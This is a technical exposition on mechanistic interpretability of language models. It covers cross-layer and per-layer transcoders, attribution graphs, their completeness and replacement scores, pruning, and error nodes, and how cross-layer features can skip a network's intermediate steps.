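On this test, the 18-layer replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled the prompts at random from open text like that used to train language models. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. Agreement on half the prompts is far above chance, since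 the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. But the replacement model alone would have given a different answer on the other half, so Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits in a version with the errors for each prompt added back.

Match rates can be much higher on other prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used PLTs for four Qwen-3 models to trace how language models store and retrieve facts from earlier conversations. They report that each replacement model matched the original on 146 to 148 of 150 prompts (97.3% to 98.7%). But the prompts came from three fixed templates, one for each memory operation, and each ended partway through a structured answer. In one template, the next word had to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether the replacement models included corrections for their errors on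 each prompt, which would make near-perfect agreement automatic.

Even without such corrections, agreement depends heavily on how close the probabilities of the original model's top two tokens were. If they were 40% and 38%, a small error can reverse their order, whereas at 95% and 1% a much larger error leaves the top token unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues removed the most confident predictions, while a template that allows only a few answers may produce many of them. The difference between 50% and 98.7% is therefore weak evidence of which transcoders are better.

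Lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee closer agreement with the network's output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with substitutes made from the network's own most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. The neuron versions had higher reconstruction error, but their output probabilities were closer to the original network's. They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect the network's behaviour. Draye and colleagues likewise treat reconstruction error as a proxy for graph quality, but when they trained for a graph score directly, the results were unstable and noisy.

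### A feature the network doesn't have

Olah's absolute-value network computes ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) for each coordinate. The extra feature that the transcoder acquired, after he repeated the point p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …] in its training data, has the form

contribution to y = p × ReLU(g(p · x) − b)

where g and b are constants. He calls it a datapoint feature, because it activates on p and outputs p. With the invented values g = 1 and b = 2, its activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is correct. At (1, 1, 0, …), p · x is only 2 and the feature is off. The transcoder kept its features for the first three coordinates, but their directions had rotated so that they no longer activated at p.

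The transcoder memorises a point this way only if the point recurs in its training data and training rewards sparsity. A feature reserved for a point seen once would hardly reduce the loss. Sparsity matters because the datapoint feature handles p with one active feature instead of three, which could cut the sparsity penalty there by up to two-thirds. When Olah varied the repetition and the sparsity pressure, their product determined whether datapoint features formed, so more repetition could make up for weaker sparsity pressure.

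Transcoders for language models are likely to meet both conditions, because their training rewards sparsity and ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. But language models also memorise some passages, and a datapoint feature for one of those is correct. Olah could tell that his datapoint feature was false because he knew the network's formula. In a language model, such a feature could reflect a passage the model memorised or be an artefact of the transcoder's training, and the examples that activate it would look alike in both cases.

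The two mechanisms differ in how they respond to a small change. Lower the first coordinate of p from 1 to 0.9. The network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The activation of the invented datapoint feature falls to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so its outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobians at p record the same difference. For the first three coordinates, their rows are

network: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

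datapoint feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

The network's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's Jacobian has nonzero entries off the diagonal, so the first and third inputs also affect the second output. A circuit traced through the datapoint feature would include these influences, which don't exist in the network.

### Matching the Jacobian

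Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. Comparing the weights directly wouldn't work, since different weights can implement the same computation. For example, a ReLU neuron with doubled input weights and halved output weights does exactly what it did before. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is unaffected by such changes. It is a sum with one term for each active neuron, the product of that neuron's output and input weights, so it also records which neurons are active together. The extra loss is

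‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. (*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2025, has a different aim. That method trains SAEs on either side of an MLP so that each output feature depends on only a few input features.)

Computing the loss in full would be very expensive. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, so the Jacobian of one MLP at one token position has about 6.6 million entries. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results:

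average over v of K‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

K is a constant that depends on the distribution of v. The product Jv gives the output's response to a small step in the direction v, and software can compute it efficiently without constructing J.

The example above shows why the estimate works. The two Jacobians differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the full loss is 6. If each coordinate of v is chosen at random to be 1 or −1, then K = 1. The squared length of the difference is 12 when v is (1, 1, 1) or its negative, and 4 for the other six vectors. The average over all eight is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, which equals the full loss.

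In the toy problem, adding this loss removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated. Olah points out that a transcoder could match the Jacobian without making its main mechanism any more like the network's. An active feature's effect on the Jacobian depends on its weights but not on how active it is. A feature with input and output weights of 10 and an activation of 0.01 adds only 0.1 to the output but 100 to an entry of the Jacobian. Training could add such features to correct the Jacobian with little increase in an L1 penalty. The tanh penalty discourages this because it is closer to a fixed penalty for every active feature. Olah also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

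A perfect match may not be desirable. If a network in superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for that feature when it is active, and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten components would reproduce interference as if it were part of the mechanism. But if Cammarata is right to doubt superposition, some of the weak components may be computation that an explanation should include.

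### Attempts on language models

Researchers have measured how well transcoders match the Jacobians of real MLPs, but published tests of Olah's training loss still seem limited to the toy problem. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Jacobians in the 18-layer model by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity appeared to fall as transcoders grew, although reconstruction error also fell with size in the same model. A researcher who judged transcoders by error alone might therefore choose a less faithful one.

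Part of the mismatch comes from the transcoder's form. At a given input, each active feature responds to one direction and writes to one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian with at most 50 independent components, even if the MLP's Jacobian has more. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried replacing features with larger units, each of which applies a small matrix to the residual stream when it is active. For the same number of active units, this matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better. The larger units are harder to interpret because they have no fixed output direction, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

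The limit on components doesn't explain the whole gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, and nearly all of it came from features that closely copy single neurons. They also calculated the best score that any matrix with the same number of components could reach. In late layers the transcoders scored well below that limit, and keeping only the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did. A low score is hard to interpret if some of the Jacobian is interference, but this comparison shows that a closer match was possible without more active units.

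*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a "bridging loss" to the training, which helps the transcoders' outputs work with the network's later layers. Without it, reconstruction error stayed very low, but the output probabilities moved further from the original model's when transcoders replaced its layers, especially the last few. The bridging loss doesn't compare Jacobians, so a transcoder could still pass the right information to later layers while computing it differently from the MLP it replaces.

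In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) train the substitute to be accurate over a region of activations around each example. This also limits the error in its Jacobian. If two functions differ by at most δ everywhere in a region, their changes between any two points there can differ by at most 2δ. The datapoint feature would fail this test at points near p. Ladner and Althoff used formal verification, which proves a bound on the largest error in the region instead of sampling points from it. After their training, the proven bound for an SAE on GPT-2 was about 90% lower, and the SAE had fewer active features. However, an SAE only has to reproduce its own input, so the result shows a more robust description of the activations. Whether a transcoder trained this way would recover the MLP's mechanism has not been tested.

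## Drawing the graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for a particular prompt and call the result the local replacement model. The attribution graph describes this model's computation. Their first worked example is the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N".

### Correcting the substitute

The researcher first runs the original network on the prompt. She stores the residual stream, the output of each MLP, each head's attention pattern and the numbers used for normalisation. (Before attention heads or an MLP read the residual stream, the network divides the vector by a measure of its size.) She then gives the stored residual stream to the CLT and subtracts its estimate of each MLP output from the real one:

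error = y − ŷ

This gives one error vector for each MLP at each token position.

Next she replaces the MLPs with the CLT and adds the stored errors back as constants. If an MLP wrote 5.0 to some coordinate and the CLT's estimate is 4.2, the constant is 0.8. The first layer's corrected output then equals the original's, so the next layer receives its original input. Its features have the same activations as before, and its stored error corrects its output too. The same holds at every later layer, so the corrected model gives "DAG" exactly the same probability as the original did.

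Finally, she freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their stored values. This doesn't change the output, because the network would compute the same values on this prompt. But it makes everything between the features linear, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended where it did.

The procedure also works with per-layer transcoders. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used it this way on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They stress that the corrected model matches the original only on the prompt that supplied the errors, so each new prompt needs new constants and a new graph.

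### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error vectors and the candidate output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions appears as two nodes. Edges end at features and outputs, and the weight of an edge from source s to target t is

edge(s→t) = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the source feature's activation on this prompt, and wₛₜ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. If the only route between two features is the residual stream at one position, wₛₜ is their virtual weight. Attention heads can also carry the source's output to the target's position, and the full expression covers every such route:

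wₛₜ = Σₗ eₜ · Jₗdₛₗ

The vector dₛₗ is what the source writes at layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum covers the layers the source writes to before the target reads. Jₗ is the frozen Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in the residual stream where the source writes to the resulting change where the target reads. "Frozen" means the calculation holds the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant. An effect that passes through a third feature therefore doesn't count towards this edge and appears in the graph as two other edges.

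Suppose, to invent numbers for the acronym prompt, that a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4. From the last position, one attention head gives "Digital" a weight of 0.5. The head's matrix turns the feature's output into a vector whose dot product with the encoder of a "say D" feature is 0.8. Then w = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the edge has weight 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. If the "say D" feature also receives 0.7 from a feature for acronyms, 0.5 from error nodes and −0.2 from token embeddings, its total input is

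1.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.6

In the local replacement model, the edges into each feature sum exactly to its pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold applies.

One backward pass from a target gives the weights of all the edges into it, so the computation required grows with the number of active features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that automates the procedure. By default, it starts from the fewest output tokens that together have 95% of the probability, up to ten, and traces back from at most 7,500 feature nodes. Hanna and Ameisen report that building a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

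Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the acronym contains more than the three paths from Digital, Analytics and Group. The features for single letters feed into features that promote "DA" and then "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also support the output. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry there without passing through another MLP. "National" has almost no influence, although its initial is why the answer is "DAG" and not "NDAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

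The published diagram is simpler than the graph because each box is a supernode, a group of features that the analyst treats as one. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. All three promote the same later features, and all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

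### Why an exact match is weak evidence

The corrected model would match the network's output even if the transcoder produced zero for every input. The error at each layer would then be the MLP's entire output, and the graph would contain tokens, error nodes and outputs but no features.

The sums at each feature are no better as evidence, because the terms would add up even for an encoder vector chosen at random. Apart from the fixed rescaling, a feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The stream is a sum of contributions, so the dot product splits into one term for each contribution.

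Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with a Taylor approximation shows that a wrong mechanism would become visible when the input changes. Suppose an MLP computes x², and x = 2 on the prompt, so the output is 4. The transcoder has learned 3x − 3, which gives 3. Adding the error of 1 makes the corrected transcoder compute 3x − 2. It agrees with the MLP at x = 2, but at x = 3 the MLP gives 9 and the corrected transcoder gives 7.

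A first-order Taylor approximation would do a little better because it matches the slope as well as the value. At x = 2 it is 4x − 4, which gives 8 at x = 3. The correction only adds a constant, which can't change the transcoder's slope, so it removes the error in the output but leaves any error in the Jacobian. The edges depend on how the features respond to their inputs, which the correction doesn't change.

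The graph also takes the set of active features as fixed, which can cause large errors when an input changes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs that link SAE features at one layer to SAE features at the next. Most of the SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each position, such as 16, and set the others to zero. Across five public pairs of SAEs, removing one feature at the earlier layer changed which features were active at the next in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change.

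A standard graph predicts no change for a feature that was inactive before the removal. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change at all. When Li used the same edges but reselected the 16 strongest features after the predicted change, the error fell to 0.121. Most of the error therefore came from the fixed set of features, not from the edge weights.

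This problem may be smaller in other graphs. For a pair of SAEs with ReLU features, whose activations rise smoothly from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Any number of Ameisen and colleagues' JumpReLU features can be active at once, but their activations jump when they cross the threshold. Li did not test JumpReLU features.

### Influence along every path

An edge describes only one step. To measure how much a token or feature matters to the output by all routes, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight. They then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that a node's inputs become shares that sum to 1. The matrix A holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives that of three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them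 all up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because the graph has no loops.

Take an invented graph with a token x, an error node, two features P and Q, and one output. The shares are:

| Target | From x | From P | From Q | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | – | – | – |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 |
| Output | – | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Working back from the output gives each node's influence on it:

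Q: 0.5

P: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

x: 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7

error: 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3

These four numbers are the output's row of B. The influences of x and the error node sum to 1, because every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. P and Q lie along those paths, so their influence overlaps with that of x and the error node. If the graph has several outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by each output's probability.

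Taking absolute values discards the difference between promoting and suppressing. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football", and both count as influence. If a feature adds 2 to the output by one route and subtracts 2 by another, both routes add to its influence even though its net effect is zero. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that ignores suppression altogether.

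A feature can also have high influence without deciding between two answers. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". They measured how much of the influence on the output passed through features for the planned word. The share was larger when a model correctly chose "an" than when it didn't, but it was never large. They think much of the rest passed through features that activate when an article is needed, which raise the scores of both "a" and "an".

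### Two scores for how much the graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use B to calculate two scores. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features. In practice, this is the tokens' share of the influence that reaches the output. In the invented graph it is

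replacement score = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70

The graph completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs and asks what share of them comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. It then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. Non-error nodes supply 0.8 of the output's input, all of P's and 0.8 of Q's, so

graph completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.8 / 2.1 ≈ 0.86

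Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. When an error node feeds Q, completeness still counts Q's edge to the output as explained, while the replacement score excludes all the influence that the error node passes on through Q.

For a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness scores, which cover single steps, for the CLT graph (0.80) and the PLT graph (0.78). The replacement scores, which cover whole paths, differed much more, at 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the PLT graph. Longer paths can produce such a gap, and paths through PLTs tend to be longer. If errors supplied 20% of the input at every step, 0.8² = 64% of a two-step path's influence would be free of errors, but only 0.8⁴ = 41% of a four-step path's. Across a larger set of prompts, switching from PLTs to CLTs also improved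 the scores more than any other change to the method, and adding features helped by diminishing amounts.

Neither score measures whether the features match what the network computes. An error node lowers both scores, but a false feature, such as the datapoint feature in Olah's toy model, counts as part of the explanation. A transcoder that replaced its errors with false features would therefore score higher.

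Der and colleagues found that the scores can improve while the edges become less accurate. They built graphs from SAEs on a 7-billion-parameter model for conversations of two, four and six turns. Both scores rose as the conversations got longer, but the edge weights correlated less well with the measured effects of changing features in the model. They expected the lower correlation, because longer texts allow more effects that a linear approximation omits, but they did not explain why the scores rose.

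The scores don't measure whether the features' labels are correct either. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from examples of text. They took one feature to represent sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Mistaking a step in the calculation for its result changes the account of the mechanism but doesn't affect either score.

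### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then rank the remaining edges similarly and keep those that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between preserving important paths and producing a readable graph. Both thresholds are still the defaults in *circuit-tracer*.

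For a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", they report what different node thresholds cost:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Every removed node counts as an error in a pruned graph's scores. Pruning from 236 nodes to 55 makes the graph much easier to study but raises the unexplained share of the inputs from 13% to 30%.

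A threshold discards contributions that are individually small, even if they add up to a large share of the influence. For example, pruning could remove a hundred features that each have 0.2% of the influence, which is a fifth of the total. How much of a graph survives therefore depends on how evenly the network spreads its computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a diffusion model that has separate streams of activations for text and images. Graphs for text features started out smaller than those for image features but were larger after pruning at the same 80% threshold. Influence was concentrated in a few of the image features but spread more evenly across the text features. This makes the size of a pruned graph a poor measure of how complicated the behaviour is.

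Pruning can also make a graph look more complete than it is. In the invented graph, the influences of the four nodes sum to 2.1, and x, P and Q account for 1.8, which is more than the 80% threshold. The smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold therefore excludes the error node. The pruned drawing shows an unbroken path from the token to the output, and a reader would have to check the scores to learn that 30% of the influence came from the error.

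The supernode diagrams in papers simplify the graph further. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the analyst picks out the parts that seem most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues publish scores for the larger graphs behind these diagrams but deliberately don't score the diagrams themselves. The diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem.

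Neuronpedia, a website where people can build and share attribution graphs, does score hand-picked subgraphs. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its versions of the two scores credit only the features that the analyst has grouped. "Completeness" can therefore refer to a full graph, a pruned graph or a selection from one, and a score for one of these can't be compared with a score for another.

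### What the error nodes hide

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, even though a layer's error depends on the prompt. The error is the difference between what the MLP and the transcoder compute from the same residual stream, which varies with the prompt. So in the invented graph, some or all of the 0.3 from the error node may have started at the token x. The graph shows how much the missing computation affects the output, but not what it computes or which inputs it uses.

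Sometimes error nodes hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, in a request with many scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused, so it had evidently detected something harmful in the text. The graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the model's answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

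Ameisen and colleagues point out that such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data, so a poor reconstruction is unsurprising. But the method may therefore fail on the prompts that investigators most need to explain. For example, people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways.

The errors may arise partly because the dictionary is too small to have a feature for every concept the network uses. Larger dictionaries should gradually remove that part, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that some error would remain. The study split the errors of SAEs into a part that a linear function of the activations could predict and a nonlinear remainder, then trained new SAEs on each. The SAE trained on the remainder had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features than the one trained on the predictable part. Another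 test also suggested that the remainder contains fewer features still to be learned. Adding features may therefore recover some of the missing computation but leave a part that doesn't divide neatly into features. The study looked at SAEs, whose errors concern the description of activations, and transcoder errors may have a different make-up.

Li's experiments show that the SAE's errors also change when features change. Li removed features from Pythia-70M and tried to predict how this would alter the model's preference for the correct verb form. For each prediction, Li inserted a graph's predicted feature activations at the next layer and held the SAE's error there constant, as an attribution graph does. The graph that predicted the features more accurately was worse at predicting the output. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph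 and 0.237 for assuming no change.

The features that switched on or off changed the SAE's reconstruction more than the removal changed the model's real activations. In the model, the SAE's error also changed, which cancelled the excess. With the error held constant, the excess remained, so the predicted output was wrong even when the changed features were identified correctly.

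## Features that span layers and the steps they skip

Error nodes mark where an attribution graph is incomplete. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also skip a step of the network's computation without producing any error, because its features can write directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues had a good reason to give features this ability, and they noted the risk.

### One concept over many layers

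A network often processes the same concept in several consecutive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues built one graph with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They call this amplification, since similar features activate each other in sequence. A PLT needs a separate feature at every layer involved, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the concept with one feature where it first appears and give that feature a decoder vector for each later layer that adds to the concept. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

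For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output had a length of 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. A shorter path has fewer features to interpret and is less likely to be missing one. If a dictionary has a 90% chance of containing each feature in a chain of seven, it contains all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and one missing feature stops the researcher from tracing the path further back.

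But in the PLT graph, unlike the CLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the network itself does this, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful in this case.

The scores for attribution graphs don't show whether the shorter account is correct. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025), a review by researchers from several laboratories, reports that CLTs generally get higher replacement scores than PLTs, even with the same number of parameters. But shorter paths tend to raise this score, even when the CLT shortens them by skipping a step that the network takes.

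CLT features often write mostly to layers after the one they read from. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of each feature's squared decoder length that goes to these later layers in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For features that don't resemble any single neuron, the share was generally above 80%. A feature that wrote equally to m layers would have a share of (m − 1)/m, so 80% corresponds to five layers. In late layers, a distinct group of features that read the same direction as a neuron had a share of about half. Even these features represent more than the neuron does, since a neuron writes only to its own layer's MLP output. The additional writing could record amplification, or it could replace later steps.

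### Amplification or a further step

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things a cross-layer feature might represent. In cross-layer superposition, several consecutive layers act like one large MLP, and each adds to the same feature without relying on an intermediate result from the others. In a multi-step circuit, one layer computes an intermediate feature and a later layer turns it into a different one. A single cross-layer feature describes cross-layer superposition correctly, but it leaves out the intermediate feature of a multi-step circuit.

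They suggest comparing the directions the layers write to. If an earlier layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layer's output, it is computing something else rather than amplifying the same feature. They also describe a causal test in which the researcher stops the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers contribute independently and fail if the later layer needs the intermediate result.

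The Copenhagen chain shows that the two criteria can conflict. Its features all represent the same concept, but each one helps activate the next, so blocking the connections between them would weaken the later ones. Amplification therefore lies between the two categories, and a CLT that merges the chain represents the concept correctly but omits the dependence between layers.

### A Boolean network with two steps

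To study a case in which they knew the true steps, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand. It has four inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

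If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a = b, both are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only when both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

All nine values have their own place in the residual stream, so they can't interfere with each other.

Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained PLTs for comparison. With enough pressure for sparsity, the CLT reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, using about two active features per input. All the active features were in the first layer, although the network computes its answer in the second.

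The CLT had learned a lookup table. It used eight features, four of which each recognise one of the four inputs that make the expression true. These write the correct values to the outputs of both layers. The other four detect that a pair is equal and set that pair's intermediate values to zero. A simplified version of a feature for a true case would be

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This feature is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. It can write 1 to e and g in the first layer and 1 to i in the second, so no second-layer feature is needed.

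The PLTs also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the second step. Their second-layer features learned nonzero weights only for e, f, g and h, although they could have read a, b, c and d, which were still in the residual stream. These features activated only when the whole expression was true.

The two accounts predict different results when e is deleted after the first layer. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the network then computes i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so its answer changes from true to false. The lookup feature has already read the original inputs, so it still writes 1 to i. A researcher who relied on the CLT would conclude that e has no effect on the answer.

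### Why training favours the shortcut

A CLT's training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and neither depends on how many steps the computation takes. Letting an active feature write to more layers adds relatively little to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the feature's joined decoder vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers instead of just one, the norm in the penalty triples (√9 = 3), whereas adding the nine lengths separately would give 9.

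The tanh function further reduces the added penalty for writing to more layers. Suppose that c · ‖d‖ · a is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, so its penalty, in units of λ, is tanh(2) = 0.964. A second decoder vector of the same length raises the value to 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and the penalty to 0.993, an increase of 0.029. A second feature with the same activation and decoder length, which could represent the network's real second step, would add another 0.964. TopK transcoders have no such penalty, so they don't penalize additional decoder vectors at all.

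A shortcut usually needs a larger dictionary, which limits how far the Boolean result applies to language models. With n pairs of inputs instead of two, the network could compute the expression with 2n + 1 neurons, but a lookup table would need a feature for each of the 2ⁿ combinations that make the expression true. For 20 pairs, that is 41 neurons against more than a million features. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, which would force a CLT to represent more of the intermediate steps. But the penalty applies to active features, not to the size of the dictionary, and only one of the million would need to be active at a time. The shortcut should therefore be most likely where a few cases make up most of the data.

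### Early features in language models

If CLTs for language models take such shortcuts, they should use a disproportionate share of their active features in early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with about 10,000 features per layer and a target of 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the PLTs jointly with one summed loss, which let them, like the CLT, use more features in some layers than in others. The PLTs had a similar number of active features (L0) at every layer, while the CLT's L0 was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later layers.

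Other groups have found different patterns. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath include a report from a team that used TopK features and found that the number of active features per layer generally rose through the network before dropping sharply in the last few layers. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire also trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and used it to trace how the model names a year later than a given one. The features with the strongest edges to the output were often in later layers. The early concentration may therefore depend on the CLT's training or the choice of prompts.

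Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using an open CLT and Google DeepMind's open PLTs. They took equal numbers of memorised passages, prompts they had written themselves and sentences from the internet. (The text gives the total as 60 prompts, but a figure caption gives 45.) For each layer n, they calculated

share(n) = positive edge weight from features in layers up to n / positive edge weight from features in all layers

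This share grew roughly in proportion to depth with the PLTs, but it jumped almost at once with the CLT because nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT could produce them too. If a network amplifies a concept over ten layers, a CLT should record it in the first of those layers and use fewer features in later ones. An edge from a cross-layer feature combines what the feature writes at all its layers, so the share attributes work to an early feature even if the network does that work much later. The Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so they may differ in other ways besides how many layers a feature can reach. Lange and colleagues describe their evidence from language models as preliminary.

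### Two accounts of a memorised licence

Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short text included with much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got opposite accounts of how the memorisation works.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". One promotes the word and its relatives, such as "sold" and "sale". The other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, including "edit", "build" and "install". General features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences feed into the first group, along with some direct connections from the words of the licence. On this account, the model relies mostly on its ordinary knowledge of language, with a small correction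 from memorisation.

The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that activates at exactly the commas in the licence's list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either encode a token's identity or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features. On this account, the model looks up the licence and uses no general grammar.

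To test the present-tense features, they had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features activated in the expected places on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. They then steered the model under study by changing its activations along the features' directions while it ran. Pushing modestly against the present-tense features (−0.7 times) changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, which the model couldn't have memorised, this steering shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

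The activation test is good evidence that these features respond to something more general than the MIT licence, though they missed nearly half of the lists. A CLT that merged them into a feature for the licence alone would lose something that applies to many other texts. The steering result is weaker evidence about how the model produces "sell". The features are in the last few layers and promote present-tense verbs, so steering against them would make those verbs less likely even if the model normally produced "sell" another way.

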